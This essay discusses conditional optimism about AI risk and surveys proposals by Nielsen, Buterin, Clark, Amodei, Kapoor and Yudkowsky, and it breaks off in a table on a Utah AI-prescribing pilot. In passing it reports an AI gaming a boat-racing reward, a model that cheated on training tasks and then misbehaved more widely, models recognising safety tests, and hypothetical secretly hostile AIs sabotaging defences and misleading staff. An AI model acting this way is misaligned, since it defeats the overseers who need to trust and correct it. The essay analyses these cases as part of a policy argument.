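Crawford, a former software engineer who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, would rather drop the word "optimist". In *Why I'm a proud solutionist* (2021), he argues that a person can reasonably be optimistic or pessimistic about a specific question, but that both words are too imprecise to serve as an identity. Optimists tend to play down problems, and pessimists are reluctant to believe in solutions.

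Crawford's model is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the British Isles were at grave risk of running out of food. The population was growing, and the nitrogen deposits that farmers used for fertiliser were being used up. Crookes wanted chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, and within about fifteen years they were doing so in factories. His warning had most of what a conditional forecast needs, because he predicted hunger unless chemists found a new source of fertiliser.

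Crawford calls this attitude solutionism, which means fully acknowledging problems, investigating them at the first hint of trouble, and working hard to solve them. He distinguishes it from techno-solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technological solution. Seat belts and air bags made roads safer, for example, but so did driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving.

Crawford also counts safety as part of progress. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he writes that electric wiring caused so many fires in the 1890s that some insurers suspected a wave of arson. Insurers funded a testing organisation, Underwriters Laboratories, which tried out products as careless people would use them. One cheap toaster burst into flames after six minutes. The laboratory didn't trust manufacturers to send typical samples, so it also bought goods on the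 open market. By 1923 it had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance. Customers would pay noticeably more for products with its label, so manufacturers had a reason to pay for the tests.

Here a body that lost money when things went wrong had both the motive and the skill to meet the condition. Crawford's account of smog is less comforting. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a small box of coated ceramic rods that turned some of the pollutants in exhaust gas into carbon dioxide and water. "We can get rid of this menace if we want to," he told his audience. Car companies began an intense search for ways to cut emissions only a decade later, after legislators in California and in Washington passed clean air laws. Their engineers had to find metals that would not wear out and a structure that would survive heat and vibration for years. Catalytic converters became standard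 in new cars in 1975, and by the early 1980s emissions of unburned fuel and carbon monoxide were 96% lower than in the 1960s. Houdry was right about what engineers could do, but the converters took about twenty years to become standard, and the pressure to adopt them came mainly from legislators.

Laws weren't enough by themselves either. After a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, the United States required companies to test drugs before selling them. Government scientists then needed two decades to work out how to do the testing, down to the number of rats and dogs in each group.

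Testing delays new drugs, but Crawford denies that it slows progress, because people want drugs in order to be healthy and an untested drug may not make them so. In his *Draft for comment*, he called safety a "part" of progress. Readers pointed out that each further gain in safety tends to cost more than the last, and that some risks are worth living with. In the revised version he called safety a "dimension" of progress, which people can trade against speed or cost. This is more accurate, but it makes for a weaker slogan, because two people can both favour safety and still disagree about every actual measure.

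In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress, 2023), Crawford applied solutionism to AI. He urged fellow enthusiasts to admit the risks and help solve them, partly on principle and partly because worried voters would otherwise choose a harsher programme. One reader replied that nobody on the enthusiasts' side opposed safety, only "too much safety too soon". On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, another reader pointed out that an optimistic solutionist thinks almost any attempt at safety will work and a few mistakes will do little harm, while a pessimistic one could accept all of Crawford's principles and still expect nearly every attempt to fail. Another suggested asking what the next step is and breaking it down until somebody can take it, which would give solutionism more content than it has as an attitude.

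Crawford also wrote that people should look for risks to find safer ways forward, not "in order to slow or stop progress". This rules out some answers before anyone has examined the problem. Elsewhere he is more flexible. The *Draft for comment* accepts bans that are temporary or narrow, such as one on experiments that make germs more dangerous. He admires the biologists who in the 1970s paused certain genetic experiments until they could meet at Asilomar in California to agree on safety procedures. Everyone knew what had to happen, who had to do it, and that the experiments would wait until then.

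### Where progress advocates and risk worriers part

In a June 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, Crawford set out his disagreements with people who worry about existential risk. The exchange was titled *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Crawford spoke for progress studies, whose supporters study how progress happens and want more of it.

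Crawford thought the two groups disagreed about how robust progress is. He thought effective altruists saw it as almost unstoppable, so that opposing it could gain at most a decade or two to prepare. He saw it as fragile, because most inventive periods in history were short and died out. If progress always resumes, we lose a few years of benefits during a pause, but if it doesn't, the loss could be far greater. In an earlier forum post, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, he worried that technology would be on "indefinite hold until we somehow become better people". He was asking people who worry about a technology to set a condition too. Anyone who wants to stop a technology until it is safe should be able to describe what would allow it to start again.

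They also disagree about whether to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Crawford said that people on his side often refuse to, because there are too many unknowns. Collier agreed that such figures can create a false sense of rigour and that they lump together very different disasters. But she thought that refusing to estimate was itself a strong claim, since it implies that nobody can tell whether the world is heading for a sudden transformation or for centuries of business as usual. Collier's argument is stronger. Crawford supports spending money on AI safety, so he must think the danger is more than negligible, and a rough range would let others judge whether his measures are proportionate to it.

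Crawford and Collier were closer on steering technology than their groups' reputations suggest. Both liked the idea of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Collier's examples were monitoring sewage for new viruses and secure machines for making DNA. Crawford wanted more detail about which technologies would be protective, and complained that without it the idea turns into general calls to slow down. An example from their discussion illustrates his concern. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea, once thought people might need to build advanced AI sooner to defend against self-replicating nanotechnology.

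Both also wanted to develop a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, which suggests that people with very different forecasts can fund the same research. Effective altruists hope the light will stop an engineered plague, while Crawford looks forward to the end of ordinary respiratory disease.

They disagreed more about AI regulation. Crawford accepted thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits in advance to how it will handle more capable models. He rejected licensing for large training runs and any agency that must approve AI systems before release, especially one that wants them "proven safe". Collier had no fixed view on particular measures, but noted that competent regulators can be good for an industry, as in aviation. She also conceded that people who raise the alarm can't control how strongly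 the public reacts. She considered American overregulation of nuclear power a terrible mistake that grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons.

Crawford lists what companies should do, but under his proposals only the company itself can keep a model that fails its tests off the market. In his book he tells scientists and engineers that it is "up to you to judge when it is ready". They know the technology best, but so did the people who wrongly cleared the shuttle for launch. Underwriters Laboratories earned its reputation by making that judgement itself instead of leaving it to manufacturers.

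Collier also doubted whether progress needs an optimistic public at all. Cars, plastics, radio and electrification mostly came from the half-century before 1930, when people were very anxious about what machines were doing to their lives. She suspects that the confidence of the 1950s, which progress advocates often admire, came from stability. A few decades of history can't settle the matter, but they are evidence against the idea that a frightened society stops inventing. Crawford answered that he too distrusts passive optimism and wants an "optimism of the will", meaning the determination to create a better future. That commitment doesn't depend on any forecast. Yet in Big Think's *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations*, he makes a causal claim, that "to make progress happen, we have to believe in it".

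### Danaher's modest defence

Danaher defends that claim the most carefully. He calls optimism a stance, meaning a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time. The optimist commits to the view that good prevails over bad. He thinks improvement alone isn't enough for optimism. If life is mostly bad, giving everyone an extra ice cream each week makes the world a little better but doesn't give anyone grounds for optimism.

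A techno-optimist adds that technology plays a key role in making good prevail. To defend this, she needs four premises. She has to state the relevant facts, choose the values by which to judge them, argue that the good prevails by those values, and show that technology is an important part of the reason. Steven Pinker, for example, cites gains in life expectancy, wealth, education and many other measures over the past 250 to 300 years. Using so many measures makes it hard for a critic to avoid his conclusion by rejecting just one.

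The premises are harder to support when they concern the future, because nobody knows the facts yet. Danaher calls this the irrationality critique and considers it the most serious of the five he discusses. Michael Keary makes one version of it, objecting that climate models assume smooth technological progress, although past progress came in bursts and often by luck. In *How to Think about Progress*, Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) also warn against overestimating how quickly people can advance technology.

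The philosopher Alexander Wilson takes the critique much further. He argues that without reliable probabilities, optimists can only be deliberately ignoring the facts, yet they still expect their attitude to improve the result. Wilson thinks this makes sense only if "the future retroactively compensates the optimistic stance", so that people are rewarded for having believed in a good future, an idea he regards as superstition.

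Wilson's charge fits anyone who thinks that believing is enough. It doesn't fit James's climber, whose confidence steadies her legs before she jumps, and nothing in that story runs backwards in time. Danaher's reply relies on causes of this ordinary kind. He borrows from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who holds that optimism helps when it concerns a person's own power to reach her goals and moves her to make realistic plans. She warns against believing that everything will be fine and that one can sit back. Danaher extends her theory from individuals to humanity, in four claims:

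1. It is reasonable to believe that technology can play a key role in making good prevail. This is at least possible, and perhaps probable.
2. Whether it happens depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together.
3. By believing that they can achieve it together, people make it more likely, because they become more likely to act.
4. People should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

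The first two claims are modest and hard to deny. The first requires only a possibility, so a person could accept it while expecting failure. She would then have hope and efficacy, but not optimism in the ordinary sense of expecting success.

The argument depends on the third claim, and Danaher's evidence for that claim concerns individuals. He cites research on patients with HIV, breast cancer or other chronic diseases, and on couples who idealise each other. People with positive beliefs about their prospects tended to do better. Some of these beliefs may have been a result of doing better, since a patient who is recovering has good reason to feel positive. Even if the beliefs did help, they could do so directly. A hopeful patient may suffer less stress and take better care of herself, and someone who thinks well of a partner may treat that partner more kindly.

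A society's confidence has no such effect on a virus or a power station. It can help only by changing what people do, and a citizen or a company, unlike a patient, can leave the work to others. In the example of the ten organisations, some confidence that the others would contribute made contributing worthwhile, but too much made it pointless. Shared belief is more promising where people hold back only because they fear acting alone, like the passengers on James's train.

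The climate experiments came close to testing the third claim directly, and messages about what society could do had almost no average effect on engagement. This leaves Danaher's claim without good evidence but doesn't refute it, since a short message is a poor substitute for a conviction held over years. How much action can achieve also limits the benefit. If people's efforts would raise the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.60, and a more hopeful culture made those efforts ten percentage points more likely, the chance of success would rise by two percentage points.

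The fourth claim then faces a dilemma. If people should believe only that success is possible, cultivating the belief will change little, because most of them already hold it. If they should believe something stronger, such as that they will probably succeed, they need evidence for it. Otherwise they would be trying to believe it because it would be useful, as Clifford's shipowner did.

Danaher's condition is that people choose the right goals and build the right institutions, which comes close to "if we do the right things". He adds that a society needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into working technology, and he thinks present institutions are weak at selection. Markets select what is profitable and democracies select what the majority prefers, but neither selects specifically for what is good in the long run. He doesn't propose a better method or say which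 institutions to build. Humanity as a whole must meet his condition, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is, and he has no plan for failure. However, he set out only to show that one kind of techno-optimism is not irrational, and he succeeds.

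## Hopeful positions on AI that take catastrophe seriously

Several writers on AI set more specific conditions than Danaher does. They think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but that people can still prevent it. The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* popularised a word for this mixture of dread and hope, though one critic complained that the film lacks a perspective of its own. The writers have strong views and disagree mainly about what people have to do to prevent a catastrophe.

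### Nielsen and recipes for ruin

The scientist Michael Nielsen worked on AI in the early 2010s and later began to doubt that he should have. He considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book on neural networks offline. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that the greatest danger is that somebody will discover a "recipe for ruin", a way of causing mass destruction that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow.

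Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry safely. Anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would think it absurd that joining them could destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, insisted that the bomb would never go off.

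Whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin depends partly on which defences people already have. A virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to an immune one. But Nielsen thinks some recipes might be "dominant", meaning that no defence would work well against them. People could then protect themselves only by suppressing the research that leads to such recipes.

Superintelligence makes all this more urgent because it would speed up discovery. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains how AI could also make existing knowledge more dangerous. The people able to release a plague today are probably highly trained biologists with good careers and a lot to lose, so they seldom want to. An AI system that coached anybody through the steps would give that ability to people who already have the motive.

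Nielsen thinks the main problem with AI is how much power it gives to whoever directs it, whereas many people assume it is keeping AI under control. A doomsday cult with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be a disaster, so he believes humanity could die out even if researchers learned to make AI systems do exactly what their developers intend.

This line of thought made him deeply pessimistic until a friend prompted him to ask whether someone who accepted it could still be an optimist. He concluded that "the future is made by optimists", because they have the vision and drive to act, but that they tend to make good futures only if they are wise, and bad ones if they are foolish. A foolish optimist is like a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong, while a wise one tries to understand the danger thoroughly and then works to overcome it.

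An observer can tell wise optimists from foolish ones before the outcome is known, by checking whether they have studied a danger and are doing anything about it. Nielsen's wise optimist thinks the outcome will probably be very bad without an enormous effort, and he sees no guaranteed solution. In the terms used so far, he has hope and efficacy, and is a conditional optimist.

He bases his hope on the past four centuries, in which technology gave individuals far more power to do harm, yet most people became much safer because institutions and habits of cooperation improved even faster. As a boy he expected nuclear war, acid rain or the hole in the ozone layer to kill him. He now sees "a type of hubris in pessimism", because people easily confuse not knowing a solution with there not being one. Richard Feynman made this mistake after working on the atomic bomb. When he saw people building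 a bridge in New York, he thought they were crazy, because it would all soon be destroyed. Nearly forty years later he was glad they had ignored people like him.

Eighty years without a nuclear war is the same kind of evidence as NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger, and only survivors are around to be reassured by it. The ozone layer is a better reason for hope, because people found out why it was thinning and removed the cause. But they had decades to do so, and a recipe for ruin might leave very little time.

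### Safety that markets will not supply

Nielsen's condition is that people keep producing enough safety to match the power of their technology. Markets provide some of this safety. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, and sales never recovered. Other manufacturers studied the crashes and built much safer planes. Nielsen calls this a safety loop, and it works well when a danger harms customers quickly and visibly.

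The loop works badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or falls on somebody else. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. The market had replaced an obvious danger with a hidden one, because CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Governments ended that harm by treaty. Du Pont, the largest producer, helped, having spent more than a decade looking for substitutes, and it stood to profit from the change. Nielsen uses "non-market safety" to mean safety that companies have no short-term commercial interest in supplying.

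AI companies have good commercial reasons to make their products polite and reliable, and to stop them from giving criminals advice. But this may speed up the whole industry, since such products sell better, and it does little to prevent harm from systems that other people build or alter. Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, in which participants asked two versions of an open AI model, Llama 2, how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused. A version retrained to remove its restrictions gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. They might have found it elsewhere, more slowly, but the experiment shows that a developer's precautions may offer little protection once other people can change the model.

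He proposes "coceleration", which means developing safety and capability together, on the condition that safety stays sufficient. This has to mean that safety gains on capability rather than just keeping pace, because even a small risk makes ruin almost certain in the end if it never falls.

To get more non-market safety, governments could tax dangerous AI systems in proportion to the harm they might do, but that harm is hard to estimate. Even for carbon emissions, the American government's estimate of the damage from each tonne went from roughly $50 under President Obama to less than $10 under President Trump and over $200 under President Biden. The hidden dangers of an AI system are much harder to measure. Nielsen suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security flaws.

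He also reluctantly considers more surveillance. Companies that make about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA already check orders against a list of known pathogens, but customers can easily evade the checks, and the companies keep records that reveal their customers' plans. Cryptography could help keep those plans private. A company could check an order in encrypted form and store an encrypted copy. If a new disease appeared, an outside authority could issue something like a search warrant, which would unlock only the matching order.

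Nielsen calls this "an idea of last resort", because watching people gives the watchers power over them. The watchers can also be dangerous. In 2001, somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the culprit was an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation.

### Shared visions and honest companies

None of this will happen unless many people want it at once. Nielsen thinks a shared vision can bring them together. At parties in San Francisco he met hundreds of people who had organised their lives around artificial general intelligence, which nobody had built. Alan Turing and others had imagined it clearly enough for later generations to make it their goal. Aeroplanes and lasers were also described before they existed. Nielsen calls such objects "hyper-entities" while they remain imaginary, and believes the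 world has too few good ones.

One vision he likes is an "immune-computer interface", a device that would detect germs around someone and adjust their body's defences before they fell ill. He thinks it would arrive much sooner if as many talented people believed in it as believe in AI. To encourage new visions, he would create a journal, a prize for the best of them, and an anti-prize for the inventor who had done the most damage to civilisation.

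A vision of this kind could give each of the ten organisations in the example a reason to think the others would contribute. It need not sap people's energy as daydreams did in Oettingen's experiments, because Nielsen wants visions that scientists can check against known principles and engineers can start to build. But a vision can draw people together whether or not the technology it describes is safe. Nielsen's own best example is AI, the technology he fears, and he points out that its development would slow down if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War.

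Nielsen considered whether he had a duty to join an AI company and help from inside, but decided against joining. He expects the companies that grow fastest to dominate, so safety work that gets in the way of growth will tend to lose support, however sincere the staff may be. He wanted to see a company make a real sacrifice for non-market safety now, rather than promise one for later. In 2024 he wasn't optimistic that any leading company would do this. He judged that OpenAI had broken its early promise to be open and not-for-profit, and that Anthropic had broken its promise to concentrate on research rather than on products that drive the market.

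Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to pause the release of new advanced models is the sort of evidence he was asking for, because the company is giving up sales. But one pause can't show whether Anthropic would keep holding back releases if rivals began taking its customers, and his argument implies that it wouldn't.

The main difficulty with Nielsen's position is that he never specifies how much safety is "sufficient" or who should decide. Time is another problem. He guessed in 2024 that superintelligence was probably one to three decades away, but Amodei wrote in January 2026 that there was a very strong chance of something similar within a few years. New taxes, prizes and cryptographic institutions may take longer than that. And if dominant recipes exist, safety can't keep up with capability, and the only hope is to hold some research back. Nielsen calls the alternative a "precautionary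 world", in which people slow down radically, and says he has not yet tried to describe it.

### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more specific about what to build. In *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", he updates a proposal from about a year earlier. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that protect more than they threaten and don't require anyone to trust a central power.

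Buterin fears that superintelligence will kill people or permanently take control away from them. He is almost as worried that people will turn for protection to somebody who never gives up power. He expects this to happen when attacking is easier than defending, because people then live under constant threat, whereas they wouldn't need a protector if defence were easy.

He imagines a new disease in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air within a day or so of scientists sequencing it, and hospitals anywhere can soon make a vaccine from free instructions. Most people do nothing special, because buildings already filter their air. About 60% wear masks when their device beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and in two months the disease is gone. No single measure has to be very effective. If each patient would otherwise infect three people and filters block half of those infections,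 1.5 remain. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent two thirds of the infections they would have caused, the figure falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks.

Buterin's hope comes partly from the progress of defensive tools, including AI itself, which makes software and medicines easier to develop. He was especially persuaded by the objection that if superintelligence is only about six years away, there will be no time to build all these defences, so people must also slow down the dangerous work. He had not proposed a way to do that.

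His first answer is legal liability. Courts could make those who use, supply or develop an AI system pay for the damage it does. He would also consider charging the owners of any equipment that an AI system took over, for example by hacking, which would give everybody a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. Liability has the advantage that it doesn't depend on today's technology, unlike a Californian bill that covered models costing over $100 million to train. Soon after that bill, a Chinese company trained an excellent model for $6 million.

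If that proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received three digital signatures each week from major international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. The pause conflicts somewhat with the rest of his plan, since three bodies that could switch off most of the world's AI would be a central power. Governments would also have to agree to the special chips before the emergency.

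In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI leads to something like utopia or to human extinction by 2030. Buterin questioned the extinction ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that if the strongest AI could turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit people's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

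Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, but doubted that anybody would be able to prepare. If the most advanced systems are all secretly hostile, he argued, the best defensive technology will come from them. These systems could fund many impressive projects and leave out the few that would stop them. He thought even a friendly AI system six months behind the leader would probably lose.

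Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, was more hopeful in the same discussion. Building factories and weapons takes years, so he thought a six-month gap might not matter. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the fifty best defensive projects and ask human experts for their own fifty. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company should be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could usually give an innocent explanation, and that the few employees who saw through it wouldn't be able to convince the rest.

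Yudkowsky argued that people do not usually prepare defences in advance, and often fail to do so even after a disaster. For example, when people started to suffer delusions after talking to chatbots, nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it.

Yudkowsky's example shows that defences often come late, but it doesn't show that they must, and Buterin is trying to get people to fund them earlier. His plan looks strongest against small groups that misuse AI, because air filters and secure software work no matter who the attacker is. It is much weaker against a superintelligence that helps design the filters. Kokotajlo accepts that the plan becomes more promising the later superintelligence arrives.

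### Warnings from Anthropic

Some people building the most powerful AI systems also combine hope with fear. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, told a conference in October 2025 that he was an optimist and "deeply afraid". The published speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), describes a technology optimist as someone who thinks people can build artificial general intelligence, perhaps soon. This is a forecast about how capable machines will become, so a person could share it and still expect a disaster. Clark was also optimistic about getting AI to work for people, but said that "success isn't certain".

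Clark traced his fear to an experiment at OpenAI in 2016. Researchers had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It found a spot where it could keep hitting the same high-scoring barrel, so it circled there, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark saw no essential difference between that boat and a language model that pursues a reward for seeming helpful. He also worried that newer models showed more signs of recognising their own situation and were beginning to help design their successors.

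Clark's condition is that the public makes companies disclose what they know. He thinks people anxious about jobs should force companies to share economic data, and people anxious about hostile AI should force them to publish what they find. He expects a crisis and wants governments to have information and policies ready when it comes.

David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. The company replied that the laws it supported did not burden its smaller rivals. Amodei has since written that Anthropic helped shape transparency laws in California and New York, and wanted them to exempt smaller companies unlikely to build the most advanced models.

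That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it doesn't show that the warnings hurt the company. Amodei himself reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold during a year of speaking up for regulation against the government's wishes. He offers this as proof that a company can be frank and still prosper, but it also means that Anthropic sacrificed little by being frank. Nielsen would look for a commitment that hurt the company. Clark could be right or wrong about the boat whatever the company's motives are.

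A more serious problem is that disclosure does not make anything safe. Everybody at OpenAI could see that the boat was on fire. Publishing the facts helps only if somebody has the power and time to act on them, so Clark's plan relies on people surviving the first crisis.

Amodei sets out a fuller position in two essays. He wrote "Machines of Loving Grace" in 2024 about what AI could do for medicine, poverty, peace and the meaning of people's lives, because he thought both enthusiasts and safety advocates had failed to give people something inspiring to fight for. In "The Adolescence of Technology", which covers the dangers, he asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared in a data centre. They might turn on everybody else, or help a terrorist or a dictator. Even if peaceful, they might put most people out of work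 or change the world too fast for anyone to cope.

Amodei nevertheless writes that if people act "decisively and carefully", their "odds are good". He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and further training seems mostly to select among these. Models' faults can be strange but fixable. In one experiment, Anthropic told a model not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers instead told it to cheat because this would help them understand the tasks, the wider misbehaviour stopped.

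Amodei wants companies to keep improving their training, look inside their models and publish the problems they find. He thinks governments should start with transparency laws and pass stronger ones if the evidence of danger grows. He would also have them keep advanced chips from authoritarian countries, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to develop AI more carefully. He considers stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because other companies and countries would continue.

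This plan relies on evidence that might not arrive in time. Amodei acknowledges that models can recognise safety tests, so there may be little evidence before the danger is real. He also undercuts his forecast of good odds, which depends on careful action, when he complains that American policymakers have mostly rejected even modest proposals because there is so much money to be made.

Buterin objects to trying to win a lead in AI. He thinks export controls come from trusting only one's own side, and that a race for dominance could combine the dangers of competition with those of centralized power. If there must be limits, he would rather they applied equally to everyone. Amodei would answer that authoritarian governments won't agree to equal limits, or won't keep to them.

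### Better institutions or a halt

Other researchers think it is a mistake to concentrate on AI's abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, classify opinions by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between an invention and its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think safety depends on slowing the technology. Defenders of existing professions and rules tend to take only the obstacles seriously, and few people take both seriously.

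In medicine, for example, enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly a computer finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics, but think the next question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve quickly and powerful models to remain widely available, so they don't think people can rely on making each model safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands. They hope society will change more slowly than technology, leaving time to reform institutions and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They set up a research organisation to study how to do both. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, rejected treating AI as a separate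 species. They write about risks in general and say much less about extinction than the other writers in this section.

They also doubt that AI is about to take over AI research. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but when they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

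Amodei grants that companies will take years to adopt AI, but thinks that this will "merely buy us time". The argument from slow change is also weaker for harm than for benefits. A hospital needs approvals, training and new equipment before it can use an AI system, but a criminal does not. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this is why resilience matters, because it puts obstacles in the criminal's way too. Their position would then be close to Buterin's and face the same problem if the attacker is a superintelligence.

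Yudkowsky and Soares think no defence would work against a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any superintelligence built with something like present methods would kill everybody, whoever built it and however good their intentions. Their only hope is that nobody builds it. They want an international treaty under which governments would monitor advanced chips and, if necessary, use force against a country that broke the rules. They suggest a low limit, with supervision required for anyone owning more than about eight of the best chips of 2024.

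This is far from the resignation that the phrase "Death with Dignity" suggested in 2022. It is also the clearest condition, since inspectors can count chips. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that countries have avoided nuclear war for eighty years because leaders understood that they would die too.

Their critics doubt that a halt would last. If Buterin is right about laptops, the limit would have to fall every year, and the inspections would become steadily more intrusive. Amodei objects that the prize is too tempting for countries to resist, but that depends on whether their leaders believe they could control a superintelligence. A government that puts its chance at 90% has a strong motive to cheat, while one that puts it at 1% would expect cheating to harm itself. Besides public anxiety, the treaty therefore requires several governments to accept a forecast that many experts reject.

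### Conditions that conflict

These writers differ over how likely a catastrophe is, but most of their disagreement is about what would prevent one, who has to do it, and what remains if those people fail.

| | What has to happen | Who has to do it | What remains if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | Safety gains on capability | Governments, researchers and new institutions | A radical slowdown, which he has yet to work out |
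| Buterin | Defences spread widely | Many independent builders and funders | A year or two with far less computing power |
| Clark and Amodei | Companies take care and disclose what they find | AI companies and democratic governments | Stricter laws, if the evidence comes in time |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Institutions reform and society becomes resilient | Governments, professions and other organisations | Whatever time slow adoption allows |
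| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nobody builds superintelligence | All the major powers | Nothing |

Some of these conditions are compatible. Nielsen at first favoured a precautionary world and grew more sympathetic to the alternative, but found that for now much of the best work was the same for both. Monitoring for new diseases and making DNA synthesis safer would help on almost any of these views.

Other conditions conflict with each other. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead, which requires them to keep building the AI systems that Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop building. Buterin wants individuals to have AI systems that are loyal to them and run on their own machines, but a strict treaty would put the necessary chips under international control.

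Much of this depends on whether current methods can make the first superintelligence trustworthy. If they can, Amodei's care could be enough, and people would die during a halt whom AI might have saved. If they can't, taking care would only delay the disaster, and a lead over other countries would be useless. The defensive strategies depend more on how many companies reach superintelligence at about the same time. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had a trustworthy system, but he expected that making a system trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

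## Turning a condition into a rule

Nielsen, Buterin and Amodei all think AI can go well if people meet certain conditions, but they mostly leave someone free to decide later whether those conditions have been met. A company that promises to proceed only "if it is safe" will make that decision under pressure from customers and competitors. Some governments and companies have written stricter conditions, but several of these changed shortly before they would have taken effect.

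A rule can help even if it doesn't make anyone more hopeful. Suppose again that the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 if people make the necessary effort and 0.2 if they don't. If a rule raises the chance of that effort from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 0.55 to 0.76.

### The parts of a binding condition

Suppose a city's inspectors must test every lift once a year, and owners must switch off any lift whose certificate has expired. This ordinary rule has everything that "go ahead if it is safe" lacks:

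- an observable trigger (the expiry date, which anyone can read)
- someone who must act (the owner)
- an independent judge (the inspector, who earns nothing from the lift)
- a deadline (one year)
- a default if nobody meets the condition (the lift stays off)

It makes no difference whether the owner is sure that the lift is safe. Romer's rising carbon tax also had a timetable, but it had nothing to stop a later government from cancelling it.

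The default matters most when people are busy or can't agree. If lifts could keep running until an inspector found a fault, a city with too few inspectors would have a lot of untested lifts. Most AI development works this way, since a company may carry on unless somebody stops it. Medicine usually requires approval first, so it offers a good example of a complete rule applied to AI.

### Utah's acne pilot

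In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that human oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on a physician checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, and it may not treat severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

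The default favours caution because Utah has relaxed its prescribing rules for one company and one use, and the ordinary rules apply again when the agreement ends. The state can end the agreement early for any reason. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance to the next stage.

A patient count alone is a poor trigger, because the AI can reach its hundredth patient while performing badly. The state's description of pilots like Nolla's adds two better triggers. Physicians must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and the AI must not have missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the prescription or pass the patient to a human. Unlike the press accounts, the description also requires two physicians at first and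 monthly rather than weekly samples at the end. Doctors and patients need to know which version applies, so it helps that Utah publishes the signed agreements.

If none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of serious harm is below about 3%. That is weak reassurance for a cream that thousands of people might use, since a 3% rate would mean serious harm to 300 of every 10,000 patients.

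| True rate of serious harm | Chance that none of 100 patients is harmed | Chance that none of 500 patients is harmed |
|---|---|---|
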